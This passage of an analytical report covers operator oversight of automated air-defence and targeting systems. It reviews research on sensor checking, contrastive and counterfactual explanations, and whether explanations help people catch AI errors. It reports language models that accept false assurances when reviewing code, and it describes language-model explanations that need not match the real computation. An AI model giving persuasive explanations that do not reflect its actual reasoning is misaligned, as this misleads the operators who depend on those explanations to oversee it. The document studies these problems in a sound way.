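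Software can make the same kind of comparison. In *Turbofan engine demonstration of sensor failure detection* (1991), Merrill, Delaat and Abdelwahab reported tests of a program on a full-scale jet engine. The program detects when a sensor has failed, identifies which one, and compensates for it. It uses analytical redundancy, which means using other readings to calculate what the doubtful one should be.

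An ecological interface may make false readings more convincing by showing them as a clear picture rather than a table of numbers. Experiments only partly support this concern. In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) gradually added random error to some of the sensors in a simulated heating process. At every level of error, people with an ecological interface reached their targets significantly faster than people with a different display. But random error is a fairly mild test because it tends to average out over time, whereas the error from a sensor that always reads too high does not.

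Reising (1999), in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, compared an ecological interface with a conventional display of measured values during sensor failures in a simulated pasteurisation plant. The ecological interface seemed to help people diagnose faults when dedicated sensors measured the quantities it displayed. When software derived those quantities from sensors elsewhere in the plant, the interface still helped people detect a failure and reason about it, but they diagnosed it less accurately than with the conventional display. On average, neither display was better for diagnosis and control.

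The same difficulty would arise in the air-defence battery, where much of what the operator sees is derived from sensor data. An operator might notice that a steep dive does not fit the rest of the picture but be unable to tell whether the radar is faulty or the computer has merged two aircraft into one. To find out, they would need to see the radar echoes that produced the displayed dive, preferably with one click.

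### Can AI do the checking?

An operator with a minute to decide cannot trace every item to its source, but software can compare thousands of records in that time. The American military has expanded this kind of review since the Minab strike. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to the Maven targeting software. Maven re-examines old intelligence and can now help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for reviewing targets before a strike.

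Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases. If it flags an outdated entry and nobody updates the database, the next planner will start with the same wrong information.

The value of an AI reviewer, like that of a second radar, depends on where it gets its information. It can check the database entry that put a building on the list against a separate source, such as a recent satellite picture or a school's website, but its agreement adds nothing if it only rereads the entry. The extra public information may therefore be more useful than the software's ability to reassess intelligence the military already had.

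A reviewer must also be willing to doubt what it reads, and language models do this unevenly. Liu and Gao's *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tested eleven configurations of language models on a similar job, looking for security flaws in short pieces of code with the help of notes from an analysis program. Some notes were deliberately false. A false assurance described a safety check that the code lacked, and a false alarm reported an existing check as missing. The models could have refuted either kind by reading the code.

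The models disputed the false alarms far more often than the false assurances. One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flawed pieces of code with true notes, but only 64% with false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised the share of sound code that it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the safety check in response and found it. Liu and Gao repeated the test on seven more models from four companies, and false assurances again swayed the verdicts more than false alarms did, on average. In four of those seven, false assurances reduced the detection of flaws by 13 to 19 percentage points. Two of the earlier configurations held up well against false assurances, but they tended to call code flawed regardless of the notes.

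Manzey's students similarly checked red lights and let green ones pass, but they had more reason to than the models did, because for most of them a green light was usually right. In military targeting, the equivalent of a false green light would be a false record that no civilians use a building. An AI reviewer that behaved like these models would be least likely to question that record.

Telling the models to be more careful did not reliably help. The most promising instruction, which presented each assurance as a claim to verify, failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. A separate verification step worked better. In one request, the model checked each note against the code, and it then received a list of the refuted notes before giving its verdict. On 300 new pairs of flawed and corrected code, this step raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points.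 A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

This was a favourable setting for an AI checker because the code contained all the evidence needed to refute a false note. An AI that reviews a target has only the records and pictures people have collected, so it can't discover a school that appears in none of them, however carefully it reads.

Adding an AI reviewer may also lead people to check less themselves. Staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence before the Minab strike, and they now have more reason to treat the absence of a warning as clearance. As a modest safeguard, the reviewer could list the sources it compared and their dates. An operator could then tell whether a target had passed a comparison with last week's satellite picture or the software had nothing new to compare.

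## What do "why" and "why not" ask, and how can a system answer?

An operator who has confirmed every reading still doesn't know how the computer got from those readings to "hostile missile". The operator can ask "why hostile?", but that could mean several different questions, and a good answer to one may be useless for another.

### The alternative behind the question

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) repeats the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When someone asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he said that was where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person asking presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

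Another philosopher, Peter Lipton, named the two parts of such a question. The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative the questioner has in mind. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed work on explanation from philosophy and psychology and concluded that people want to know why the fact occurred instead of some foil, even if they never mention the foil. Such an answer is called a contrastive explanation.

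A contrastive explanation has to cite something that separates the fact from the foil. In Miller's example, a woman opens a door because she is hot. This explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since heat is a reason to do either. "It is flying fast" has the same problem as an explanation of the air-defence track. Speed is a reason to call the object a missile rather than a helicopter, but not rather than a fighter jet, which is also fast.

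Lipton thought contrastive questions were usually easier to answer than plain ones, because the answer can leave out everything the fact and the foil have in common. If the only foil is "anything other than a missile", a complete answer would have to list every cause of the label. He also thought a sensible foil must have a history largely similar to the fact's. A missile and a jet share so much that their few differences are informative, whereas a missile differs from a weather balloon in almost every way.

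The foil can be another label for the same object, but it can also be another object or the same object at another time. Miller describes a classification by the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber that covers all three. An operator might ask why this track is hostile when the one beside it is friendly, and the answer might be that only the other one replied to the radio query. Or the operator might ask why the track is hostile now when it was unknown 20 seconds ago. If the answer is that it has since dropped below a certain height, the operator knows which change to confirm. Van Bouwel and Weber think that some why-questions have no foil and that people often ask these out of curiosity, but an operator with one minute to decide probably has another reason for asking.

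Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants automatically generated plans in three scenarios and collected 168 questions about them. Of these, 157 began with "why", and the researchers sorted 151 (90%) into seven contrastive forms. This is weaker evidence for foils than it looks, because almost half of the 151 took the form "why is this action in the plan, rather than not being in it?" The foil there is only the absence of the action, so those participants may have had no particular alternative in mind.

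### From WHY and HOW to "why not something else?"

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, one of the first systems that could answer such questions. It advised doctors on infections by applying several hundred if-then rules. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the work by members of the project, traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule the program was working on, in programming code. The group realised that doctors might find the rules useful in English. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added another command, HOW.

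*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977, gives an example in which MYCIN displays a question about whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program prints that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism, followed by three facts already established and the rule that combines them with the missing fourth. Typing WHY again moves one step up the chain of reasoning, to the organism's identity, and HOW moves back down. When the doctor types HOW next to the result of a laboratory stain, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

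WHY therefore explained why the program needed a fact, whereas an air-defence operator who asks "why hostile?" is asking something closer to HOW. "You said so" may be the most useful answer in the exchange, because it shows the doctor where the program stopped reasoning and relied on an input. The equivalent answer for the battery would state which radar measured a height, and when.

MYCIN could also explain why it had *not* reached a conclusion. It recorded every rule it tried, whether the rule succeeded and, if not, why it failed. It could then look up the rules that would have led to the missing conclusion and report what had blocked them.

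The doctors' questions were harder to interpret than the rules. According to the project's history, some simple questions could mean four or five things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before. MYCIN treated each question separately, so it could not use earlier ones to work out the foil. It also had no record of why a rule's conclusion followed from its conditions. But in a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations were the most important requirement for such a system.

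A system can avoid the ambiguity by letting people choose their question from a list. *Designing the Whyline*, by Ko and Myers, presented a tool that let programmers ask why their program did or didn't do something. A later version, described in Ko and Myers's *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output*, builds its list of "why did" and "why didn't" questions from the program's code and a record of what happened when it ran. *Answering Why and Why Not Questions in User Interfaces*, by Myers, Weitzman and colleagues, applied the idea to ordinary desktop software, such as word processors that change a user's text automatically. Each question on such a list has an explicit foil, and the software can answer it.

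In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of a system's decisions with automatically generated explanations, then tested their understanding of the system. The explanations they compared covered why the system had made a decision, why it had not made another, what it would do if the inputs were different, and how to get it to produce a given result. People who saw "why" explanations understood the system better and trusted it more. Those who saw "why not" explanations understood it less well than the "why" group but still performed adequately.

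That result may not count against "why not" explanations for operators, because the participants were learning how a system worked in general. A "why" explanation shows a whole set of conditions that leads to a decision, while a "why not" explanation may show only the one that was missing. Someone learning the rules would prefer the whole set, but an operator who already knows the system and doubts one label may need only the missing condition. Greater trust is also not always an improvement, and the experiment measured understanding, not whether people caught the system's mistakes.

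In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI and framed it around questions that a user of an opaque system might ask. The first two were "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?". The others were about when the system succeeds, when it fails, when the user can trust it and how to correct an error. The first two are about a single decision, and an operator can ask them at the console. Operators should learn in training when the system fails, but the Patriot crew in Kuwait did not.

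IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a draft on AI ethics from the engineers' professional association, similarly recommends that weapons have interfaces that allow "interrogation of system goals, reasons and constraints", so that the user could be held culpable. Holding the user culpable is fair only if the operator has time to ask and the system can answer the operator's actual question.

### Answers from rules

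Suppose that the battery's radar shows an object flying at 300 metres per second, at an altitude of 3,000 metres, with no reply from its transponder. It is really a friendly jet whose transponder has failed. The computer applies four invented rules:

- A track is a hostile missile if it is faster than 250 metres per second, is below 5,000 metres and sends no reply.
- It is a friendly aircraft if it sends a valid military reply.
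- It is an airliner if it sends a civilian reply and is slower than 280 metres per second.
- It is unknown if none of the other rules applies.

To answer "why hostile?", the computer prints the rule that applied, with the reading that met each condition. To answer a "why not" question, it finds the rules that could have produced the foil label and prints the conditions that failed. The table shows how much the answer depends on the foil.

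| Question | Answer from the rules | What the operator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Why not a friendly aircraft? | No military reply | The list of flights due back, or a voice call to the pilot |
| Why not an airliner? | No civilian reply, and too fast by at least 20 metres per second | Civilian air traffic control, or the speed on a second radar |
| Why not unknown? | It met all three conditions for a missile, but would be unknown at 250 metres per second or slower, or at 5,000 metres or higher | The speed and altitude on a second radar |

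Each answer names readings that the operator can compare with something outside the computer. That makes "why not" more useful here than a general "why", whose answer would list three true conditions and might only reassure the operator. "Why not" would also be more useful than printing everything. Miller argues that a full list of causes is not yet an explanation for most people, and that a system fails to use the contrast in a contrastive question if it explains the fact and the foil separately.

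Printing the rules doesn't show whether they are good, because the computer has no record of why an object faster than 250 metres per second should be classified as a missile. An operator who doesn't know that many jets fly faster than that will see only that the object's speed, 300 metres per second, is above 250.

### The smallest change that would alter the label

Many systems have no such rules to print. A classifier is a program that assigns labels, and many classifiers learn from examples how to combine their inputs into a score. A list of everything that affected the score might contain thousands of numbers. The classifier could display a confidence of 97%, but Miller found that people are less satisfied by probabilities than by causes. A confidence figure can still help, as it did for the pilots in the icing experiment, but the operator can't tell from it which reading to check.

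Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed another approach in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. To produce one, software starts from the actual input x and looks for the most similar input, x′, that the classifier would have given the label in the foil:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = foil

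Here f is the classifier, and d measures how far apart the two inputs are. The software tries different inputs, keeps those that receive the foil's label, and returns the one closest to x. The explanation is the difference between x and x′. The software can do this by running the classifier many times, without access to its internal calculations.

For the air-defence track, suppose that a simple classifier calculates

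score = (speed − 250) ÷ 50 + (5,000 − altitude) ÷ 2,000 − 4 × reply

where "reply" is 1 if the object sent a valid reply and 0 if it didn't. The label is "hostile missile" if the score is above zero and "friendly aircraft" otherwise. The track scores 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so it is a missile.

Before the software can search for the smallest change, its designer must decide how to compare a change in speed with a change in altitude or a missing reply. Suppose a speed change of 50 metres per second, an altitude change of 2,000 metres and a change in the reply each count as one unit, and the software adds up the units. The table shows four inputs that would have produced the label "friendly aircraft".

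| Change to the track | New score | Distance from the real track |
|---|---|---|
| It sends a valid reply | −2 | 1 |
| Speed falls to 200 metres per second | 0 | 2 |
| Altitude rises to 7,000 metres | 0 | 2 |
| Speed falls to 250 and altitude rises to 5,000 | 0 | 2 |

The software would answer that it would have classified the track as a friendly aircraft if it had received a reply. This is a good answer because it directs the operator to the missing reply, and therefore to the list of flights due back.

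The answer depends heavily on the designer's choice of units. If a change in the reply counted as three units, the other three changes would tie for closest. The software might then pick one arbitrarily and tell the operator that the object would have been a friendly aircraft at 7,000 metres. This is as true as the answer about the reply, but it leaves out the broken transponder. If the designer measured distance in a straight line, as on a map, instead of adding the units, the mixed change in the last row would be the closest, at about 1.4 units. Many different counterfactuals can be correct at once, so an interface that shows only one hides the others. Showing the smallest change for each reading would be fairer, and for three readings it would take only three lines.

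Some counterfactuals are impossible. If the software treats the reply as an ordinary number, it will find that a reply of 0.5 brings the score to exactly zero with a smaller change to the real track than a full reply would need. But a transponder cannot send half a valid reply. Readings can also conflict with each other. A search that changes one reading at a time might propose a jet flying too slowly to stay in the air at its altitude. Designers can restrict the search to permitted values, or to combinations that occur in recordings of real flights. With the second restriction, however, the software may find no counterfactual for an unusual track, and operators are likely to question unusual tracks.

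In banking, a counterfactual explanation might tell a rejected applicant what income would have secured a loan, so that the applicant can try to earn more. An operator cannot make the aircraft climb, but can use the explanation to judge whether a reading could be wrong by enough to change the label. If the radar normally measures speed to within five metres per second, an error of 100 metres per second would need a serious fault, such as a track that merges two aircraft, so routine inaccuracy could not have produced the label. But if the object were flying at 252 metres per second and 5,000 metres, a reading just two metres per second lower would have changed the label, and the operator should treat the label as little better than a guess. It would therefore make sense to measure the distance between the actual and counterfactual readings by how often each sensor makes an error of that size.

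A counterfactual also can't establish what the object is. This classifier would have labelled even a real missile friendly if the missile had somehow sent a valid reply. The explanation shows which reading the label depends on, but the operator still has to find out what that reading means.

### Trying the alternative

"Why fire now?" is a question about an action, so the foil is another course of action. A planner is software that works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. To explain a plan, Krarup and colleagues turn the user's question into a constraint that represents the alternative the user had in mind, add it to the original problem, and run the same planner again. After checking that the new plan also works under the original problem, their system shows both plans side by side and highlights the differences. The user can then ask another question about either plan.

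In their example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry move pallets onto shelves. Tom sets up a shelf eight minutes into the plan, although Jerry doesn't need it until much later, and the user asks why Tom doesn't wait at least eight more minutes. When the planner delays the job, Tom gets in Jerry's way at the shelf and the last delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later than before, which gives the user a reason for the early start. However, Tom begins at minute 17 in the new plan, when starting just after minute 16 would have met the user's condition, so about a minute of the delay seems to come from the planner's choice rather than the user's suggestion.

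Now suppose that the planner in the air-defence battery recommends firing immediately. The object is 15 kilometres from the airfield and will arrive in 50 seconds, and the battery's missile needs 20 seconds to reach it. The operator asks why the plan doesn't include a call to the neighbouring battery first. The call takes 15 seconds, so the planner adds it and delays the shot:

| Plan | Time of the shot | Distance from the airfield when the missile hits |
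|---|---|---|
| Fire immediately | 0 seconds | 9 kilometres |
| Call first, then fire | 15 seconds | 4.5 kilometres |
| Wait as long as possible | 30 seconds | 0 kilometres |

This comparison shows how long the operator can safely spend checking, which neither the rules nor the classifier can show. Calling first would halve the remaining distance but still protect the airfield. An operator who sees this may decide to call.

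Both plans assume that the object is a missile. If it is a friendly jet, waiting does no harm and firing kills the crew, but the planner counted only the danger to the airfield. Its comparison can therefore make acting on a wrong label seem more urgent. The planner may also include the call without using the reply, since a fixed sequence of "call, then fire" leads to a shot whatever the other battery reports. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their method, which can force the user's suggestion into a plan but cannot guarantee that it contributes to the goal.

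They also measured how long the answers take, using 840 randomly generated questions about standard planning problems. For every problem, the median question added less than four seconds to the time needed to find a first plan, but one question added 117 seconds. In 86 cases, about one in ten, the planner found no plan within its limit of three or six minutes. The alternative may still have been possible, so an operator who reads "no alternative found" needs to know whether the planner ruled it out or ran out of time.

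Many of the questions about harder problems led to an alternative that was better than the original plan, in one case about a third shorter. The planner had missed these alternatives because it could not search every possibility in the time available. A "why not" question can therefore improve a plan as well as explain it, and an explanation facility that only justified the original plan would lose that benefit.

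### Foils that the system cannot represent

All three methods require the system to be able to express the foil. Krarup and colleagues state the condition that the user and the planner must share names for actions and objects. Miller gives the example of an imaginary program that identifies spiders and insects in pictures. A user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle, and it answers that the animal has eight legs. When the user points out that an octopus can also have eight legs, the program can reply only that its function is to classify arthropods, the group that includes spiders and insects.

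In the air-defence example, the counterpart of the octopus is a friendly jet with a broken transponder. Under the invented rules, a friendly aircraft must send a valid military reply, so a silent jet could never be labelled friendly, whatever its speed and altitude. The answer "no military reply" is accurate, but it suggests that only one piece of evidence is missing. A better answer to "why not a friendly jet with a broken transponder?" would be that the computer has no such category. The operator would then know that the label "hostile missile" does not mean the computer tested for this possibility and ruled it out.

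A list of questions like Ko and Myers' would prevent the operator from asking something the system cannot answer, but it would also hide the fact that the system's "friendly aircraft" label doesn't cover every friendly aircraft. An operator who saw "why not a friendly aircraft?" on the list might reasonably assume that it covered them all. If the screen also showed each label's definition, the operator could see which aircraft the label includes.

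### When a language model answers

A language model can accept questions in any wording. An operator could type "couldn't that be one of ours?", and the model would probably infer that the foil is a friendly aircraft. It can also use earlier questions to interpret later ones, which MYCIN could not do. This largely solves the problem of guessing what the user means.

MYCIN's replies came from a record of the rules it had used, and a counterfactual search tests every change on the classifier. A language model, however, produces its explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing forces that explanation to match the calculation that labelled the track. It might say that the object was diving steeply, although the classifier in the example receives only speed, altitude and reply. An operator who knows the inputs could reject that answer at once, but would find it much harder to tell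 whether an answer that cited the speed gave the real reason.

Free text also hides the system's limits. Miller's program reports that it cannot classify an octopus. A language model asked about a jet with a broken transponder may use general knowledge of aircraft to argue fluently against that possibility, even though the classifier never evaluated it. Even a good argument would come from the language model and would not explain why the classifier assigned its label.

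Designers can keep the convenience and avoid some of the risk by using the language model only to translate the operator's words into a formal question, such as "why not friendly aircraft?". One of the three methods would then work out the answer. The screen should show the formal question so that the operator can spot a misunderstanding. In the 1970s, MYCIN similarly restated its interpretation of each WHY before answering.

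If the language model assigned the label itself, there may be no rules to print, but software can still test a counterfactual by changing one input and running the model again. Suppose the model labels a track hostile when the report on it reads "no reply". If the label changes when the report reads "valid reply", the operator has learned something from the model's behaviour that doesn't depend on the model's own explanation. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the software would have to run both versions several times. A label that changed in nine runs out of ten would be informative, but if it also changed when the input stayed the same, the test would mainly show that the label was unstable.

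A long answer is also a problem, because the operator has to read it within the same minute. For the silent jet, two short lines would be better than a paragraph about threat profiles: a valid reply would change the label to "friendly aircraft", and the last query, sent four seconds ago, received no reply.

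## Do explanations help operators catch errors?

An operator who asks "why hostile?" and learns that the object is fast, low and silent may realise that a friendly jet with a broken transponder would look the same. But the operator may also find three reasons more convincing than a bare label, and approve the shot sooner. Designers of explainable AI hoped explanations would help people notice flaws in the machine's reasoning. The worry is that an explanation, by giving reasons for the machine's answer, can persuade people even when that answer is wrong.

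An experiment can separate the two effects only if it counts cases of right and wrong advice separately. Anything that makes people agree with the machine more often will raise their scores if the machine is better at the task than they are. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this problem in earlier studies that seemed to show explanations helping. In one of them, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI and its explanations. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so they would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

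### Explanations that persuade

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the people it advised. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. In the review tasks, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI or, in one version, a phrase picked by a researcher. No software could produce reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so a researcher wrote a short argument for each answer.

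On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw words highlighted as an explanation reached 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in the other two tasks either.

The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The logic questions are especially relevant now because the researcher wrote the arguments for wrong answers in the same style as those for right ones, and a language model can also argue well for a wrong answer.

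Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people with explanations did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. The AI mostly misjudged reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. Air-defence operators rarely get such quick feedback.

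### Explanations that make checking cheap

An explanation can make an AI system's error visible in a maze task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked online workers which of four exits led out of a maze. The workers got advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the recommended exit, while the others also saw a highlighted path to it. If the exit was wrong, the path crossed a wall somewhere.

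The highlighted path did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people with the path accepted fewer wrong exits. The researchers attribute this to people weighing the effort of checking against the benefit. Solving a small maze takes little more effort than checking a path through it, but solving a large one is much harder than following a line to see whether it crosses a wall.

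In a second experiment, people got the same route in words: left, up, right, up and so on. They accepted more wrong exits than people with the highlighted path, and did no better than people with no explanation. The words gave the same information as the path but took much more work to use.

The researchers then tried to make errors as obvious as possible by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people in this group accepted none of the wrong exits. With such a small group, the true rate may be above zero, but the result suggests that people do not knowingly follow a wrong answer when they have no reason to doubt the evidence against it.

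In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong maze exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. By contrast, a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect in the experiment on greenhouse gas figures. The size of the reward may matter, since 50 cents per maze is a lot for people who normally earned $4 per session.

A highlighted path is an unusual kind of explanation because people can check it against the maze without knowing how the AI works. This makes it closer to a proof of the answer. The experimenters also made sure that every wrong answer had a visible flaw, such as a path through a wall. But when a classifier mistakes a jet for a missile, it reports the jet's true speed and height and a missing reply, and an operator can study all three without finding a mistake.

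### Can the person verify the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the machine's answer. Learning how the machine reached its answer may help an engineer repair the machine, but it usually doesn't help someone who has to accept or reject one recommendation.

They illustrate this with two explanations that both highlight text. In the first, an AI asked where Albert Einstein was born answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. A person can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. In the second, an AI asked whether a film review is positive says yes and highlights praise for the special effects. That praise is in the review and may have produced the answer, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A person who reads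 only the highlighted words will probably accept the mistake.

A machine can also be right for a bad reason, so an operator who spots the bad reason may reject a correct answer. Even if the operator only becomes suspicious, they still have to solve the problem themselves, so the explanation has saved them no time.

To support their claim, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and ask whether the team achieved complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 cases, the explanation didn't let the person verify the AI's answer, and the team didn't achieve complementary performance. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and the team achieved complementary performance. In the remaining three, the team also did better than either alone, but the explanations may have added nothing beyond the AI's answer and confidence.

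Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known, which weakens the evidence from the seemingly perfect fit. One of the five successes, a quiz game, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, who included Fok and Weld, had apparently listed it earlier as a failure because the AI alone could beat top trivia players. Complementary performance is a demanding standard, since an explanation could prevent half of all wrong approvals and still not meet it if the machine alone remained more accurate than the team.

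An operator who spots an error may still not know the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, sorting pictures into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations always show whether it is right, so both accept its right answers and do the rest themselves. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 82% (10% + 90% × 80%), and Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches only 55%. Spotting the error helps more in air defence, because an operator who rejects a false "hostile missile" label and holds fire saves the aircraft's crew, even without knowing which aircraft it is.

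### Making people think first

People may also ignore useful evidence on the screen. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether cognitive forcing would make them use it. In the study, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise that ingredient in the photograph. Its explanation listed the ingredients it *had* recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the picture could have noticed the omission.

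In two designs, people saw the advice and explanation immediately, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was low. The three cognitive forcing designs made people click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or record their own answer first. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| Result | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
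|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers to all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreement with the AI's wrong answer | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, cognitive forcing reduced agreement with it by a quarter and more than tripled the number of right answers. But people who had never seen the advice did much better on the same questions. Forcing also barely changed the overall score. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people were right about 72% of the time with immediate advice and about 67% with forcing. The extra thinking apparently made people reject some good advice.

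The experiment can't show whether the explanations helped, because everyone who received advice also received an explanation. It found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so it gives no reason to prefer one. For the air-defence operator, a 30-second wait would use half the available time, while recording the object's height and heading might take only a few seconds.

People rated the cognitive forcing designs slightly worse than the designs without forcing. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without it, and willingness to use the system often was 3.62 against 3.78. Neither difference was statistically significant. People did find the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64). The researchers write in their summary that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which makes the drop in satisfaction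 sound larger than it was. People who trusted or liked their system more also did worse when the AI was wrong, but this may reflect differences between people more than between designs.

By one measure, forcing helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of these people who got both ingredients right from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts on the simpler task of identifying the ingredient to remove.

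Designers still recommend asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose that accountants record an estimate, see the AI's output with links to its sources, verify it, and then write down their own conclusion. They have not tested whether this improves judgment, and they warn that a mistaken first estimate can itself become an anchor. An operator who has just recorded "friendly" might stick to that answer despite good evidence of a missile.

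### Displays for people who supervise robots

The research closest to air defence concerns agent transparency, which is how much an automated system shows its operator about what it is doing and why. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed three levels of information to show. The first is the system's current state, goals and plans, the second is its reasoning and the limits it took into account, and the third is its predictions and their uncertainty. For example, a supply robot could show that it is turning left, that an obstacle blocks the direct route, and that it will probably arrive four minutes late.

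*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested three levels of transparency on participants who each acted as the operator of several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intentions. As transparency increased, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload.

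This result is more encouraging than those from the review tasks, and the kind of error may explain why. An operator who knows what the commander wants can see from the agent's reasons that it has not taken this into account. A second plan on the screen may also have made the first easier to reject.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes another experiment, by Helldin and colleagues, in which people classified targets with the help of an automated classifier. Information about the accuracy of the sensors and the uncertainty of the results helped them classify more targets correctly, but they took longer to decide and had a higher workload. This task is closer to an air-defence operator's job than managing vehicles is, and a few extra seconds may matter in air defence.

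Giving operators more information does not always help. The same review describes two experiments by Wright and colleagues in which a software agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. In the first, people were less complacent when they could see the agent's reasoning, but became more complacent again when additional information made the situation ambiguous. In the second, people knew more about their surroundings, and seeing the agent's reasoning had little effect.

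Displays of uncertainty have also had mixed results. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), operators' trust rose as displays became more transparent, but did not rise further when the researchers added information about uncertainty. That may be a good outcome, since learning that a machine is unsure is no reason to trust it more. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that an interface for managing unmanned vehicles seemed less usable to users when it displayed uncertainty, but performance improved, so a designer who relied only on users' opinions might have removed a useful feature.

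### A confident drone that was wrong

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) studied people watching several search drones at once. The screen showed a map, video from the drones, and explanations of changes in their behaviour. For example, a drone might report that it had detected mist and was flying lower and more slowly to see better. Each of 78 online workers watched one recorded mission lasting about 90 seconds. Seven people with experience of flying or developing drones watched all five missions.

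In one recording, a drone began to track an object that it wrongly reported was a person. Five of the seven drone experts accepted this false explanation, although the drone's video on their screen showed evidence against it. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their experiment can't show this because all the participants saw explanations of some kind.

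The interface design may have contributed. To avoid flooding people with information, the researchers showed a detailed explanation, including the relevant video frames, only when a drone had low confidence in its decision. The drone that mistook an object for a person was confident, so people got only a short notice. This rule withholds the most useful evidence when a drone is confident but wrong.

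The main evidence for short explanations is a small comparison. When two events happened at once, 64% of the online workers noticed both with short explanations and 48% with detailed ones. With about 16 people per recording, that is a difference of only two or three people. But the participants' comments also support short explanations. Their most common complaint was that things happened too fast, and one experienced participant had time to read the details for only one drone. An operator could probably make use of more detail about a single dangerous decision than about four drones in changing weather.

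### Evidence without a recommendation

Another way to keep an explanation from persuading operators to accept the machine's answer is to leave out the answer. In what Miller calls evaluative AI, the system presents evidence for and against several options, and the person chooses. For the air-defence track, the operator would have no "hostile missile" label to approve. The screen might list the high speed and missing reply as evidence for a missile, and an expected friendly flight on the same route as evidence for a jet.

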